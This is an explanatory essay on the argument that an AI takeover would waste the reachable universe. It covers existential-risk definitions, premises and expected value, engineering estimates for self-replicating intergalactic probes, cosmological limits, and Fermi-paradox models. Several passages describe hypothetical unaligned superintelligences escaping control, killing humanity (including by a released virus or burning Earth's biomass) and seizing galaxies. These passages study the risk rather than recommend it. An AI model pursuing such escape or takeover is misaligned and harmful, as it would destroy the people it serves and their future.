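# Human extinction as the start of a larger AI catastrophe: the argument from astronomical stakes

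## The claim and what it rests on

According to the argument from astronomical stakes, an artificial intelligence (AI) that killed or displaced humanity would spread through space and determine what becomes of billions of galaxies. Its supporters have in mind an AI far more capable than people, with goals that people do not share. They consider the loss of the good those galaxies could have held much greater than the deaths of everyone now alive.

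The best-known people who hold this view today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write: "We're worried that joy itself perishes out of the universe." In October, Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. The philosopher William MacAskill studies how good the future would be if humanity survives, but in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also groups AI takeover with extinction as a future worth roughly nothing.

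Most public argument about AI risk does not go beyond human deaths. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), written to persuade policymakers and voters, gives human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with present methods, which is alarming enough without considering the fate of other galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss other galaxies to answer the objection that protecting humanity from AI selfishly ranks today's minds above future ones. They reply that those future minds probably would not exist, or would not be happy.

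### Terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He gives two examples that fall short. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was good only at chess. The scientific community can do things no single person can, but it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

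An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers, or people generally, would want. It need not hate people to harm them. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

The same paper calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently reduce its potential to a small fraction of what it might have been. If that outcome happens, it is an existential catastrophe. A brutal world empire that lasted forever would qualify, but one that fell after ten years would not, because humanity could recover. The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also covers machines, so if an AI killed everyone and went on to run a thousand galaxies, intelligent life would not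 have ended. Calling the long-run result a catastrophe therefore requires the second half of the definition and the claim that the AI wasted the potential. Bostrom in effect counted the danger twice, listing "badly programmed superintelligence" among sudden extinctions and "flawed superintelligence" among futures in which some advanced form of life continues but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable.

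The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light sent today will never get past a certain distance, which Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts at 16.5 billion light years from Earth. Fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe lie within that distance, and the share is falling. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that they would need to be recalculated if the expansion turned out not to keep accelerating. The If Anyone Builds It supplement accepts a similar limit and says that no disaster on Earth can affect more than a few billion galaxies.

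Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $10. Bostrom reasoned this way in 2002, when he wrote that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even at a probability of about 1 percent, because so much is at stake.

### Three versions of the claim

People can mean different things by a cosmic catastrophe, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let V be the value of the future that humanity and its descendants would otherwise have had, and U the value of whatever the AI puts in its place, where an empty universe has value zero. The loss is then V − U.

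The "lost future" version depends entirely on V, the value of the future in which humanity might have settled many galaxies and lived well there. What the AI does after the extinction hardly matters, because the loss would be just as large if the AI broke down a week later.

In the "worthless universe" version, the AI also uses the stars, but for nothing of value. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes the sky ten thousand years from now, with shells around every star within ten thousand light years collecting energy that makes nobody happy. Here U is about zero, so the loss is again V, the same as if the AI had not spread. This outcome is worse than an empty universe only because an AI that already held the stars could keep everyone else out. If humanity simply died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and use the stars well. The extra loss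 is whatever those successors would have been worth.

In the "vast suffering" version, the AI creates or tolerates enormous numbers of minds that suffer, so U falls below zero and the loss exceeds V. Writers on the subject call this an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict this outcome. They expect a universe run by an AI to contain little consciousness of any kind, though they call this "just a guess".

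U could also be positive. A machine civilisation with some worth of its own would reduce the loss, and one with enough worth would cancel it. Much of the disagreement over the cosmic claim is about the value of U.

### Extinction without cosmic loss, and the reverse

Bostrom estimates that an asteroid would probably have to be between 3 and 10 kilometres across to kill everyone; bodies of 1 kilometre or more strike about once every half a million years. Such an extinction would end humanity's future in space, but the damage would be confined to Earth. No one would have put the stars to bad use, and they would remain available to any other intelligent life that came along.

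If an AI took control without killing anyone, left people the Earth and the light of the Sun, and kept the rest, people might live comfortably for as long as the Sun allows. But they would have only one star out of more than a hundred billion in this galaxy alone, with no prospect of another. Humanity would have lost almost all of the cosmos without going extinct.

People disagree about how likely such a bargain is. In a comment under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one critic estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and thinks that a takeover without those deaths would still be irreversible and probably a mistake. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on why an AI would not leave people alone and mine asteroids, is more pessimistic. It argues that an AI could get a faster start by burning living things on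 Earth for energy, and so reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach. If that is right, the AI's ambitions in space give it a reason to kill people, and the two losses would usually come together.

### The premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a useful model for breaking down this kind of argument. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the case for AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The sixth premise, which he discusses only briefly, is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Most of the argument from astronomical stakes falls within this premise. Set out in full, that argument also has six premises.

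1. Someone builds an unaligned superintelligence and it escapes human control. No superintelligence exists to test, so the evidence is indirect: experiments on present systems, incidents involving them, and the forecasts of people who study them.
2. The AI can spread far beyond the Earth. Physicists and engineers can calculate how much energy a spacecraft needs, how fast it could travel and whether it could build copies of itself on arrival. Astronomy matters too, since a sky with no visible sign of other expanding civilisations calls for an explanation.
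3. It would want to. For this there are theories about what an agent with almost any goal has reason to do, and there is the behaviour of existing AI models, which may or may not resemble that of later ones.
4. What it makes is worth far less than the alternative. No measurement can settle this. It depends on moral argument, on the unsolved question of which machines could be conscious, and on a guess about what humanity would have done with the same galaxies.
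5. The difference lasts. Cosmology sets the outer limits, but whether anyone could fix a set of goals or institutions for billions of years is a question about technology and politics. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that events well short of existential catastrophe could also have effects on this timescale, for example by locking in values or a distribution of power during the coming century. That makes the premise easier to believe, and less special to AI disaster.
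6. The loss should weigh in decisions that people make now. The evidence here is philosophical. It concerns whether a life in a distant galaxy billions of years away counts as much as a life today, and what to do about small chances of enormous losses.

Doubts about the individual premises add up quickly. If a reader gives each of the first five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. The sixth premise is a judgment about what matters, which is harder to include in this calculation.

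The lost future version doesn't need the second and third premises, because humanity's future can be lost without anything spreading, as the asteroid example shows. But it does assume that humanity was likely to spread and to do well, which is partly obscured in the fourth premise. If people would have stayed at home, or settled the galaxy and made it miserable, then V is small or negative, and the universe loses little if an AI stops them.

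### How the argument developed

Bostrom's 2002 paper contained most of the argument. It defined existential risk, described a flawed superintelligence, and observed that the region humanity could colonise is finite. In 2003, Bostrom combined these ideas in an example that has been used ever since, in which a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The 2003 paper also listed self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would be likely to develop.

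The paperclip machine illustrated one way a design error might turn out. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which followed Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, argued more generally that any future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". On this view, nearly any set of goals that leaves out part of what people care about leads to a future as empty as one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky admitted to having once believed the opposite, after a childhood of science fiction in which the heroes learn to welcome strange minds.

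Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a general readership. It set out the thesis of instrumental convergence, which says that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An AI with a modest aim might therefore still seek resources beyond Earth. Carlsmith then restated the part of the case that concerns Earth for the era of machine learning, without assuming that AI would improve explosively or that a single system would rule the world. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the stronger version and includes a fictional scenario of one such takeover.

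### Astronomical waste and astronomical stakes

Bostrom published another paper in 2003, on what he called astronomical waste, with a famous estimate of how many lives unused stars could support. It was about the value lost by delaying expansion into space. Each year of delay loses some value permanently, because stars burn unused and galaxies move out of reach. Astronomical stakes is the wider idea that the value at risk depends on what the reachable universe could hold, and it also covers the cases where expansion never happens or goes wrong.

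Writers have often confused the two. *Astronomical waste* (2023), an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, collects examples. In 2012 Carl Shulman wrote of the "Astronomical Waste" that would result if an asteroid wiped out humanity, which is a failure to expand rather than a delay. The entry suggests keeping "Astronomical stakes", the title of a 2015 talk by Bostrom, for failed or flawed expansion.

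The entry uses an estimate from the AI researcher Paul Christiano to compare delay with existential risk. The universe has lasted for roughly 10 billion years, so one should not expect its usable value to shrink much faster than one part in 10 billion a year. Ten years of delay would then reduce the future's potential value by about a billionth. A 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe during those ten years would reduce it by a thousandth in expectation, which is a million times more.

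Someone who cared only about waste would therefore want advanced AI as soon as possible, while concern for the stakes would justify a long wait for a small gain in safety. But concern for the stakes can also favour speed. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because a well-made one could protect people from other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology.

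## Engineering calculations of how far a machine civilisation could spread

The second premise is that an AI could spread far beyond the Earth. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, designed a project for sending machines to every reachable galaxy and estimated the resources it would need. They wanted to understand why no alien probes have turned up here. They assumed humans would build the machines, but the calculations also apply to an AI. In a 2014 interview for MIRI, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Muehlhauser asked how hard it would be for a civilisation on Earth with general-purpose AI to settle the stars. Sandberg thought most of the Milky Way would be straightforward if the 2013 paper's technological assumptions held.

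### Two assumptions and a 30-gram machine

Armstrong and Sandberg used exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that nobody can build now but that known physics permits and later generations could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so self-copying machines and AI should be possible. They also assumed that machines can take over any task people can perform, including building more machines. Together these assumptions remove most limits on scale, because a small set of machines with enough time and energy can grow into an industry large enough to take a planet apart.

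A superintelligence would more or less guarantee the second assumption. The first assumption covers less of the plan than it seems to, because nothing in nature the size of a seed travels between galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light and then stops. That part of the design depends on calculation alone.

The spacecraft would be a self-replicating probe, which builds copies of itself from material it finds. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine could in principle build its own copy. Its cargo, the replicator, has to land on an asteroid or planet, gather sunlight and dig out materials. In 1980 Robert Freitas used very cautious assumptions to design a replicator that would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg took that weight as the upper bound. For the lower extreme, they cited the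 smallest acorns, which weigh about a gram and are in effect solar-powered machines that build large factories for making more acorns. They settled on 30 grams for the replicator, including the AI and its manipulator arms.

That figure is a guess by analogy. An acorn grows in soil, air and water, none of which an asteroid offers in the same form. The paper's storage calculations suggest that the blueprints would fit, since a gram of DNA can hold about 10²¹ bits, but storing an AI is easier than running one. The paper's final sums therefore also use the 500-tonne figure.

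### Stopping at the other end

The launcher can stay at home, but the probe has to bring its own brakes. Rockets are a poor way to brake, because fuel has mass and the rocket must spend more fuel to slow the fuel it has not yet burned. The relativistic rocket equation gives the cost:

m₀ / m₁ = exp[ artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c) ]

Here m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ the mass that arrives, v the speed to lose, u the exhaust speed and c the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a fusion reaction between two heavy forms of hydrogen, which turns about 0.375 percent of the fuel's mass into energy. After an allowance for the engine's structure, this gives an exhaust speed of 0.0843c.

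Suppose the probe arrives at half the speed of light. Dividing artanh(0.5), which is 0.549, by 0.0843 gives 6.516, and raising e to that power gives about 676. Every gram delivered therefore needs about 676 grams at the start, so a 30-gram replicator needs about 20 kilograms.

At 80 percent of light speed the artanh term is exactly twice its value at half light speed, so the mass ratio is squared, and the same replicator needs a starting mass of nearly 14 tonnes. At 99 percent it needs more than a billion tonnes with fusion, but only about 3 kilograms with antimatter, whose exhaust would be much faster. Fission has a slower exhaust than fusion, so the calculations include it only at half light speed, where the starting mass is about 31 tonnes.

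### Sunlight from a dismantled planet

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed powering the launches with a Dyson swarm, many separate mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun and together catching most of its light. Mercury would supply the material. Half its mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

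Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight they catch becomes usable energy, and a tenth of that energy is used to launch material off the planet. Five years later the material is in orbit as new collectors, which beam their energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. With these figures, the first five-year round multiplies the collecting area several hundred times, so about six rounds are enough to enclose the Sun. In a simulation, this took 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet was dismantled in the last four years. Because growth is exponential, the details matter less than one might expect. If each round took fifty years, the job would still take no more than about three centuries.

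Heat is a bigger problem than the paper allows, since it mentions cooling Mercury's core only briefly as a concern. If nine-tenths of the energy beamed to Mercury in those last four years ended up as heat there, each square metre of the planet would have to give off more than ten times as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface, and the machines would melt. To avoid this, they would have to waste far less energy, process the material somewhere else, or work much more slowly.

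Once the swarm exists, electromagnetic launchers fire the probes straight at their targets. Earlier writers had imagined a frontier spreading slowly from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg noticed that a distant galaxy takes about as much energy to reach as a near one, since the probe coasts for longer, and that two or three stages of launching would be enough for every reachable star. The table gives their results, with distances converted to light years. Launch times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable energy and that the launchers waste half of that.

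| Launch speed | Brakes | Probe mass at launch | Furthest reach, light years | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of c | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of c | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

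The six hours in the paper's title are the time needed to launch the probes, as given in the fusion row. The launch follows decades of construction, and the probes then travel for billions of years.

### How cosmic expansion limits the journey

Gravity holds each cluster of galaxies together, but the space between clusters is expanding at an accelerating rate. Galaxies are like marks on a growing grid. Light moves at a constant speed while the squares get larger, so it crosses fewer of them every billion years. Even over all future time, it can cross only a finite number. For light leaving Earth today, the limit is the 16.5 billion light years given earlier, measured on the grid at its present size.

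Ord estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg got a much smaller number, even for probes launched at 99 percent of light speed. This is partly because their probes coast, so the expansion of the universe gradually slows them, and partly because Ord uses a newer count with more than twice as many galaxies in a given volume. A probe that stopped along the way to accelerate again could keep up its speed. If launched at half light speed, it would get about twice as far as one that coasted. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of the speed, so a civilisation spreading at a steady 10 percent of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can.

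Waiting would shrink the reachable region very little by comparison. Ord calculates that the region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, twice the rate in Christiano's rough estimate. That is still about three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, would still be reachable. If overheating stretched the dismantling of Mercury to 100,000 years, the builders would lose one part in 50,000 of their eventual territory.

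Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. This looks weaker than it did in 2021. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) reports "compelling evidence" that dark energy is decaying, based on data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, and other observations. One model fitted in the paper gave a 93.8 percent preference for a future change that might end with the universe collapsing. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) treats a collapse as a remote possibility. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory either.

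None of this has overturned the acceleration itself. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that it continues. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, argues that the DESI data count against the standard expansion history but do not show that a changing form of energy is responsible, because a modified theory of gravity could produce the same history. This uncertainty matters because the reachable region depends on future expansion, and nobody can safely extrapolate the current trend without knowing its cause. According to Ord, a moderate departure from the standard model would leave roughly similar limits. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and if the universe collapsed, there would instead be a limit on the time available.

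### Colonies that cannot call home

A civilisation that spread this far could not keep all its parts in contact. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) estimates that light can still travel about 16.6 billion light years. The outward journey uses up part of that distance, and each message between a colony and home uses more. If the civilisation expands at speed v, as a fraction of light speed, the share of its final volume that can send even one signal home is 1/(1+v)³. That share is half at about 26 percent of light speed, 30 percent at half of light speed, and about an eighth close to light speed.

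Nearer colonies could communicate for a long time, though slowly. Olson calculates that colonies in the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 successive messages with the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group before the expansion of the universe cut off contact, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away.

How far a machine civilisation would choose to spread depends partly on whether distant colonies could send anything back. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet might still gather distant resources to protect it. Olson replies that colonies too far away to send back even a signal would be worthless to such an AI, and it would presumably stop at that boundary. It would go further only if it valued what happened there for its own sake, or if each colony had its own reasons to expand.

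It also means that the builders could not correct a distant colony whose goals had drifted. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan offers some protection because it needs few stages between the first launch and the last star, which leaves fewer chances for the instructions to change. But each colony would still have to follow those instructions for billions of years without supervision.

### Where the design might fail

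Armstrong and Sandberg say that their claim to conservative assumptions may be weakest on fission. They assume engines that extract 90 percent of the energy theoretically available, while reactor designs of their day could reach a little over 50 percent. Under the rocket equation, lower efficiency sharply raises the mass required, so at 50 percent the probe that needed 31 tonnes to stop from half light speed would need about 3,500 tonnes. Even so, launching all the probes would take about two days instead of half an hour, which hardly matters for a project of this length.

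The combination of a heavy replicator and an inefficient engine is a more serious problem. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that with a 500-tonne replicator and a fusion reactor 45 percent less efficient, the launches would take a billion years. That seems too pessimistic, since the paper's own equation gives about a million years if the reactor yields 45 percent less energy, and half a billion if the exhaust is 45 percent slower. But Sandberg was right that critics should look at limits on efficiency and at how small a working replicator can be.

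Sandberg also asked how a probe could store energy for such a long trip. Uranium-235, the fission fuel, has a half-life of about 700 million years. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take two billion years to cover a billion light years, and by then more than four-fifths of its uranium would have decayed. Tritium, one of the two fusion fuels, has a half-life of only about 12 years. The probe would have to make fresh fuel on board or brake in some other way.

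A magnetic sail might slow the probe without propellant. The sail is a superconducting loop whose magnetic field drags against the thin gas in the target galaxy. Sandberg cited a calculation that such a sail could slow a probe from 99 percent of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. The 2013 design omits sails to be conservative, but if they work, the rocket equation largely stops being a constraint.

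The risk from dust is harder to dismiss. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe could survive an impact with the energy of an exploding grenade, which is the energy of a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram at 99 percent of light speed. Their calculation allowed for losses by including extra probes, each packed into a cross-section of one square centimetre while coasting. The number needed for one to arrive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies, about 31 probes are needed, which they rounded up to 40.

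The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust, so a modest error in the density has enormous effects. If the dust were ten times as common, reaching each of the furthest galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes. The paper warns that even leaving the Local Group would be difficult at such a density, but this looks overstated. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that a single probe could still reach the local supercluster if the dust were 36 times as dense as they had assumed. The civilisation would still lose most of the distant galaxies, which make up most of the total.

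Inside the Milky Way, dust can be millions of times denser than between galaxies, and sending spare probes no longer works. Probes there would need shields, or launch sites outside the galaxy's dusty disc. In 2014, Sandberg's only evidence that shields could protect them was an informal, unpublished analysis, and he ranked measuring the larger dust grains among the most urgent remaining work.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that machines never cut, weld or assemble with perfect precision, so each generation of probes might be slightly worse at building the next, even with flawless software. In his toy model, probes lose 5 percent of their function with each generation. Copying slows as function declines and stops when it falls below 10 percent of the original level, so the line dies out after 45 generations. If stars are 5 light years apart and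 probes hop from each to the next, the expansion never gets past 225 light years.

Kowald concedes that such a breakdown is avoidable. Living cells copy themselves accurately enough for errors to settle at a stable level, and engineers could design probes to do the same. He argues that nobody would pay for it, because builders who live a few thousand years at most would prefer a cheaper, faster probe that explores the nearby stars within their lifetimes. An AI that does not age and cares about distant galaxies would have no such preference. It also would not need to hop from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a spread in three stages, after which a loss of 5 percent per copy would leave 86 percent of the original function.

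Copying accuracy would still matter after landing. If a 30-gram replicator doubled until its copies matched half the mass of Mercury, it would go through about 82 rounds of copying, well beyond the 45 at which Kowald's probes fail. The builders would need to check the quality of the copies or use a few well-made originals to produce everything else.

How soon anyone could build such a replicator is disputed. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity. He thinks it may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he believes could be practical within half a century. He works at a Carleton University centre devoted to self-replication and had already described such probes as imminent in 2022. He is less optimistic about the AI that would run them. He thinks language models suit the human social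 world but lack the contact with the physical world, through sensors and movement, that a probe would need in unknown surroundings. He prefers systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

The date when expansion begins matters little to the argument from astronomical stakes, because delay shrinks the reachable universe by such a small fraction. A permanent barrier to expansion would matter, but nobody has identified one. The case that a machine civilisation could spread through the Milky Way is stronger than the case that it could reach billions of galaxies, because slow probes can cross the Milky Way, dust is less dangerous at low speed, and there is plenty of time for repeated attempts.

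### Damage to space itself

More speculatively, some technology might destroy the reachable universe without settling it. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a machine concentrated enough energy in one place to tip space into a lower state, a bubble of altered space might spread at nearly the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its way. Physicists call this vacuum decay. They do not know whether a lower state exists, and calculations put the chance of spontaneous decay very low, even over cosmological times. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* argues that the universe will more likely than not decay within 19 billion years. In a universe that expanded forever, random fluctuations would eventually produce far more observers than life did, most of them with disordered experiences. Since our experiences are orderly, the paper infers that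 the universe will probably decay before those observers outnumber us. The argument relies on the contested assumption that our observations should be typical of all observers who will ever exist. It also concerns only natural decay, and gives no reason to think that a machine could cause it. Cosmic expansion would limit the spread of a machine-made bubble just as it limits a probe.

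## What astronomical observations suggest

If machines can cross the Milky Way, and perhaps the space between galaxies, another civilisation's machines could already have done so, since many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. If civilisations were common and often lost control of AIs that then spread, one of those AIs should have reached the Solar System long ago. It could have dismantled the Earth before people evolved, or built structures that telescopes would detect. But the Earth is intact, and astronomers have found no such structures. Perhaps civilisations are rare, they seldom build AIs of this kind, the AIs remain near their home stars, or they have not had time to get here.

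### The argument for a single galaxy

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that no beings from space live on Earth now. He imagined people sending ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, with each colony later doing the same. The frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that, and Hart rounded the result up to two million years. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 such periods. Hart thought it too great a coincidence that aliens could be on their way but not yet here, because the first starfaring species would have had to take 5,000 periods to appear and humanity would have had to follow within one.

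Hart also rejected explanations that rely on what aliens choose to do. The inhabitants of one star might prefer contemplation to travel, but every civilisation in the galaxy would have to keep that preference for hundreds of thousands of years. The same objection applies to AI. If thousands of civilisations have built superintelligences, a single one that expanded could fill the galaxy, even if the rest stayed in their home systems. Hart concluded that humanity is probably the first civilisation in the Milky Way.

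In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating probes. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler 2007) restates the argument with a computer of human-level intelligence aboard a present-day rocket. The builders would pay for only one probe. It would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, but its descendants would visit every star in the galaxy within 100 million years, or within a few million if they travelled at a tenth of light speed.

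Tipler considered whether a species might decide not to launch probes for fear of losing control of them. He answered that intelligent machines would be the species' "mind children", and that its biological descendants would also turn into something else in time. This answer would do little to reassure a cautious species. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because an AI that has already escaped its makers doesn't need their approval to launch probes.

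### Extending the argument to other galaxies

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, worked out how rare such expansions must be for any of the universe to remain free. His model has three parameters: the rate λ at which an average galaxy starts an expansion, the speed u at which the expansion travels, and the earliest time at which one can begin. A galaxy stays free only if it starts no expansion of its own and no wave arrives from elsewhere. If expansions start at random and independently, the fraction of galaxies filled by now is

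f = 1 − exp{ −λ [ T + (4π/3) n u³ ∫ D(t)³ dt ] }

Here T is the time since expansions became possible, n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and u is a fraction of light speed. D(t) is the distance that light sent at time t has traveled by today, measured on the growing grid described earlier. The integral runs over all possible starting times.

Kipping based the earliest start for expansions on the star Kepler-444, which is about 11 billion years old and has five small planets. Rocky planets therefore existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. If life everywhere needs the 4.5 billion years it took on Earth, expansions could begin 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping considers this very cautious and prefers a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, since somewhere planets probably formed earlier or life evolved faster.

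| Speed of expansion | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Expansions that would fill half the universe by now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

Ten times as many expansions would fill 99.9 percent. Suppose every galaxy had produced one civilisation like ours, and one in ten thousand of those had built an AI that spread at a tenth of light speed. Using the later of Kipping's two rows for that speed, only about one galaxy in 10³⁰ would still be unoccupied, or far less than one in the observable universe.

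In this deliberately crude model, every expansion lasts forever, moves at the same speed and instantly fills each galaxy it reaches. Expansions also never slow down, so the probes must refuel along the way. Other researchers have simulated expansions that leave large regions empty, partly because settlers pass over unsuitable worlds. Kipping replies that machines would stop at a wider range of worlds than settlers would.

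He also finds it odd that the rate must be so low, around 10⁻²⁰ expansions per star per billion years, and compares it to the physical constants that seem finely tuned for life. This seems less puzzling than he suggests, because if a starfaring civilisation requires a long series of unlikely events, multiplying their probabilities soon gives a number that small. Tipler cites an estimate by the biologist Francisco Ayala that puts the chance of intelligence evolving on a planet with single-celled life below one in 10 to the power of a million. Even if that estimate is wrong, the range of possibilities is wide.

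### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different puzzle, that humanity seems to have arrived early. The paper assumes that life must pass several "hard steps" to reach our level, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n such steps in time t then grows as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance.

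About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If their planets stay habitable for a trillion years or more, fewer than 1 percent of civilisations should arise as early as ours. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity would be among the earliest 11 percent, assuming six hard steps. We would not be so early if small, long-lived stars were bad for life, for example because of their flares, but Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life elsewhere must follow a path like Earth's.

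According to the "grabby aliens" hypothesis, no civilisations will arise late in the universe's history because there will be no room for them. A grabby civilisation expands in all directions at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and prevents anyone like us from arising there. Once such civilisations have filled the universe, no empty regions will remain, so any civilisation that arises in an empty region must do so early.

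This model also has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. Complex life here has about 1.1 billion years left, and the first life took about 0.4 billion years to appear. Hard steps should on average divide the 5.4 billion years of habitability into equal parts, so the 1.1 billion years implies about 4 steps and the 0.4 billion years about 12. They use 6 as a middle estimate. They set the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that our own date is a typical one for them to start. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that nobody has seen one.

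Slow expansions would be easy to see. A wave moving at a tenth of light speed has filled only a thousandth of the volume its light has reached, so for every wave that had reached us, about 999 others would be visible on the way. If slow waves change how galaxies look, we should see several hundred of them in Kipping's half-filled universe. A wave moving near light speed would give almost no warning, because it would arrive just behind its own light. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, probably expand at more than a third of light speed.

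With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The fact that we see no alien civilisations is therefore compatible with their already controlling nearly half of the universe.

Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard-steps assumption in 2025, and he left it out of his model for that reason. Without it, the date of humanity's appearance may not be surprising, and the estimates of how soon we would meet other civilizations lose much of their support.

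The model also implies that we should expect even one other civilisation in the whole history of the Milky Way only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations at our stage becomes grabby. Someone who thinks that a civilisation like ours nearly always expands, whether through people or through an AI that replaces them, should therefore expect to find no neighbours in this galaxy.

### AI as the reason for the silence

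The "great filter" is Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from turning into a civilisation that fills space. It may lie in our past, for example at the origin of life, or in our future. Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that the filter is AI. He expects AI to advance faster than civilisations can settle other planets, so a civilisation would still be confined to one world when the danger came. AI-directed weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a virus to get rid of its makers. On this account, civilisations send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. Under optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, one or two civilisations would be broadcasting in the Milky Way at any time, and present radio searches would probably miss them.

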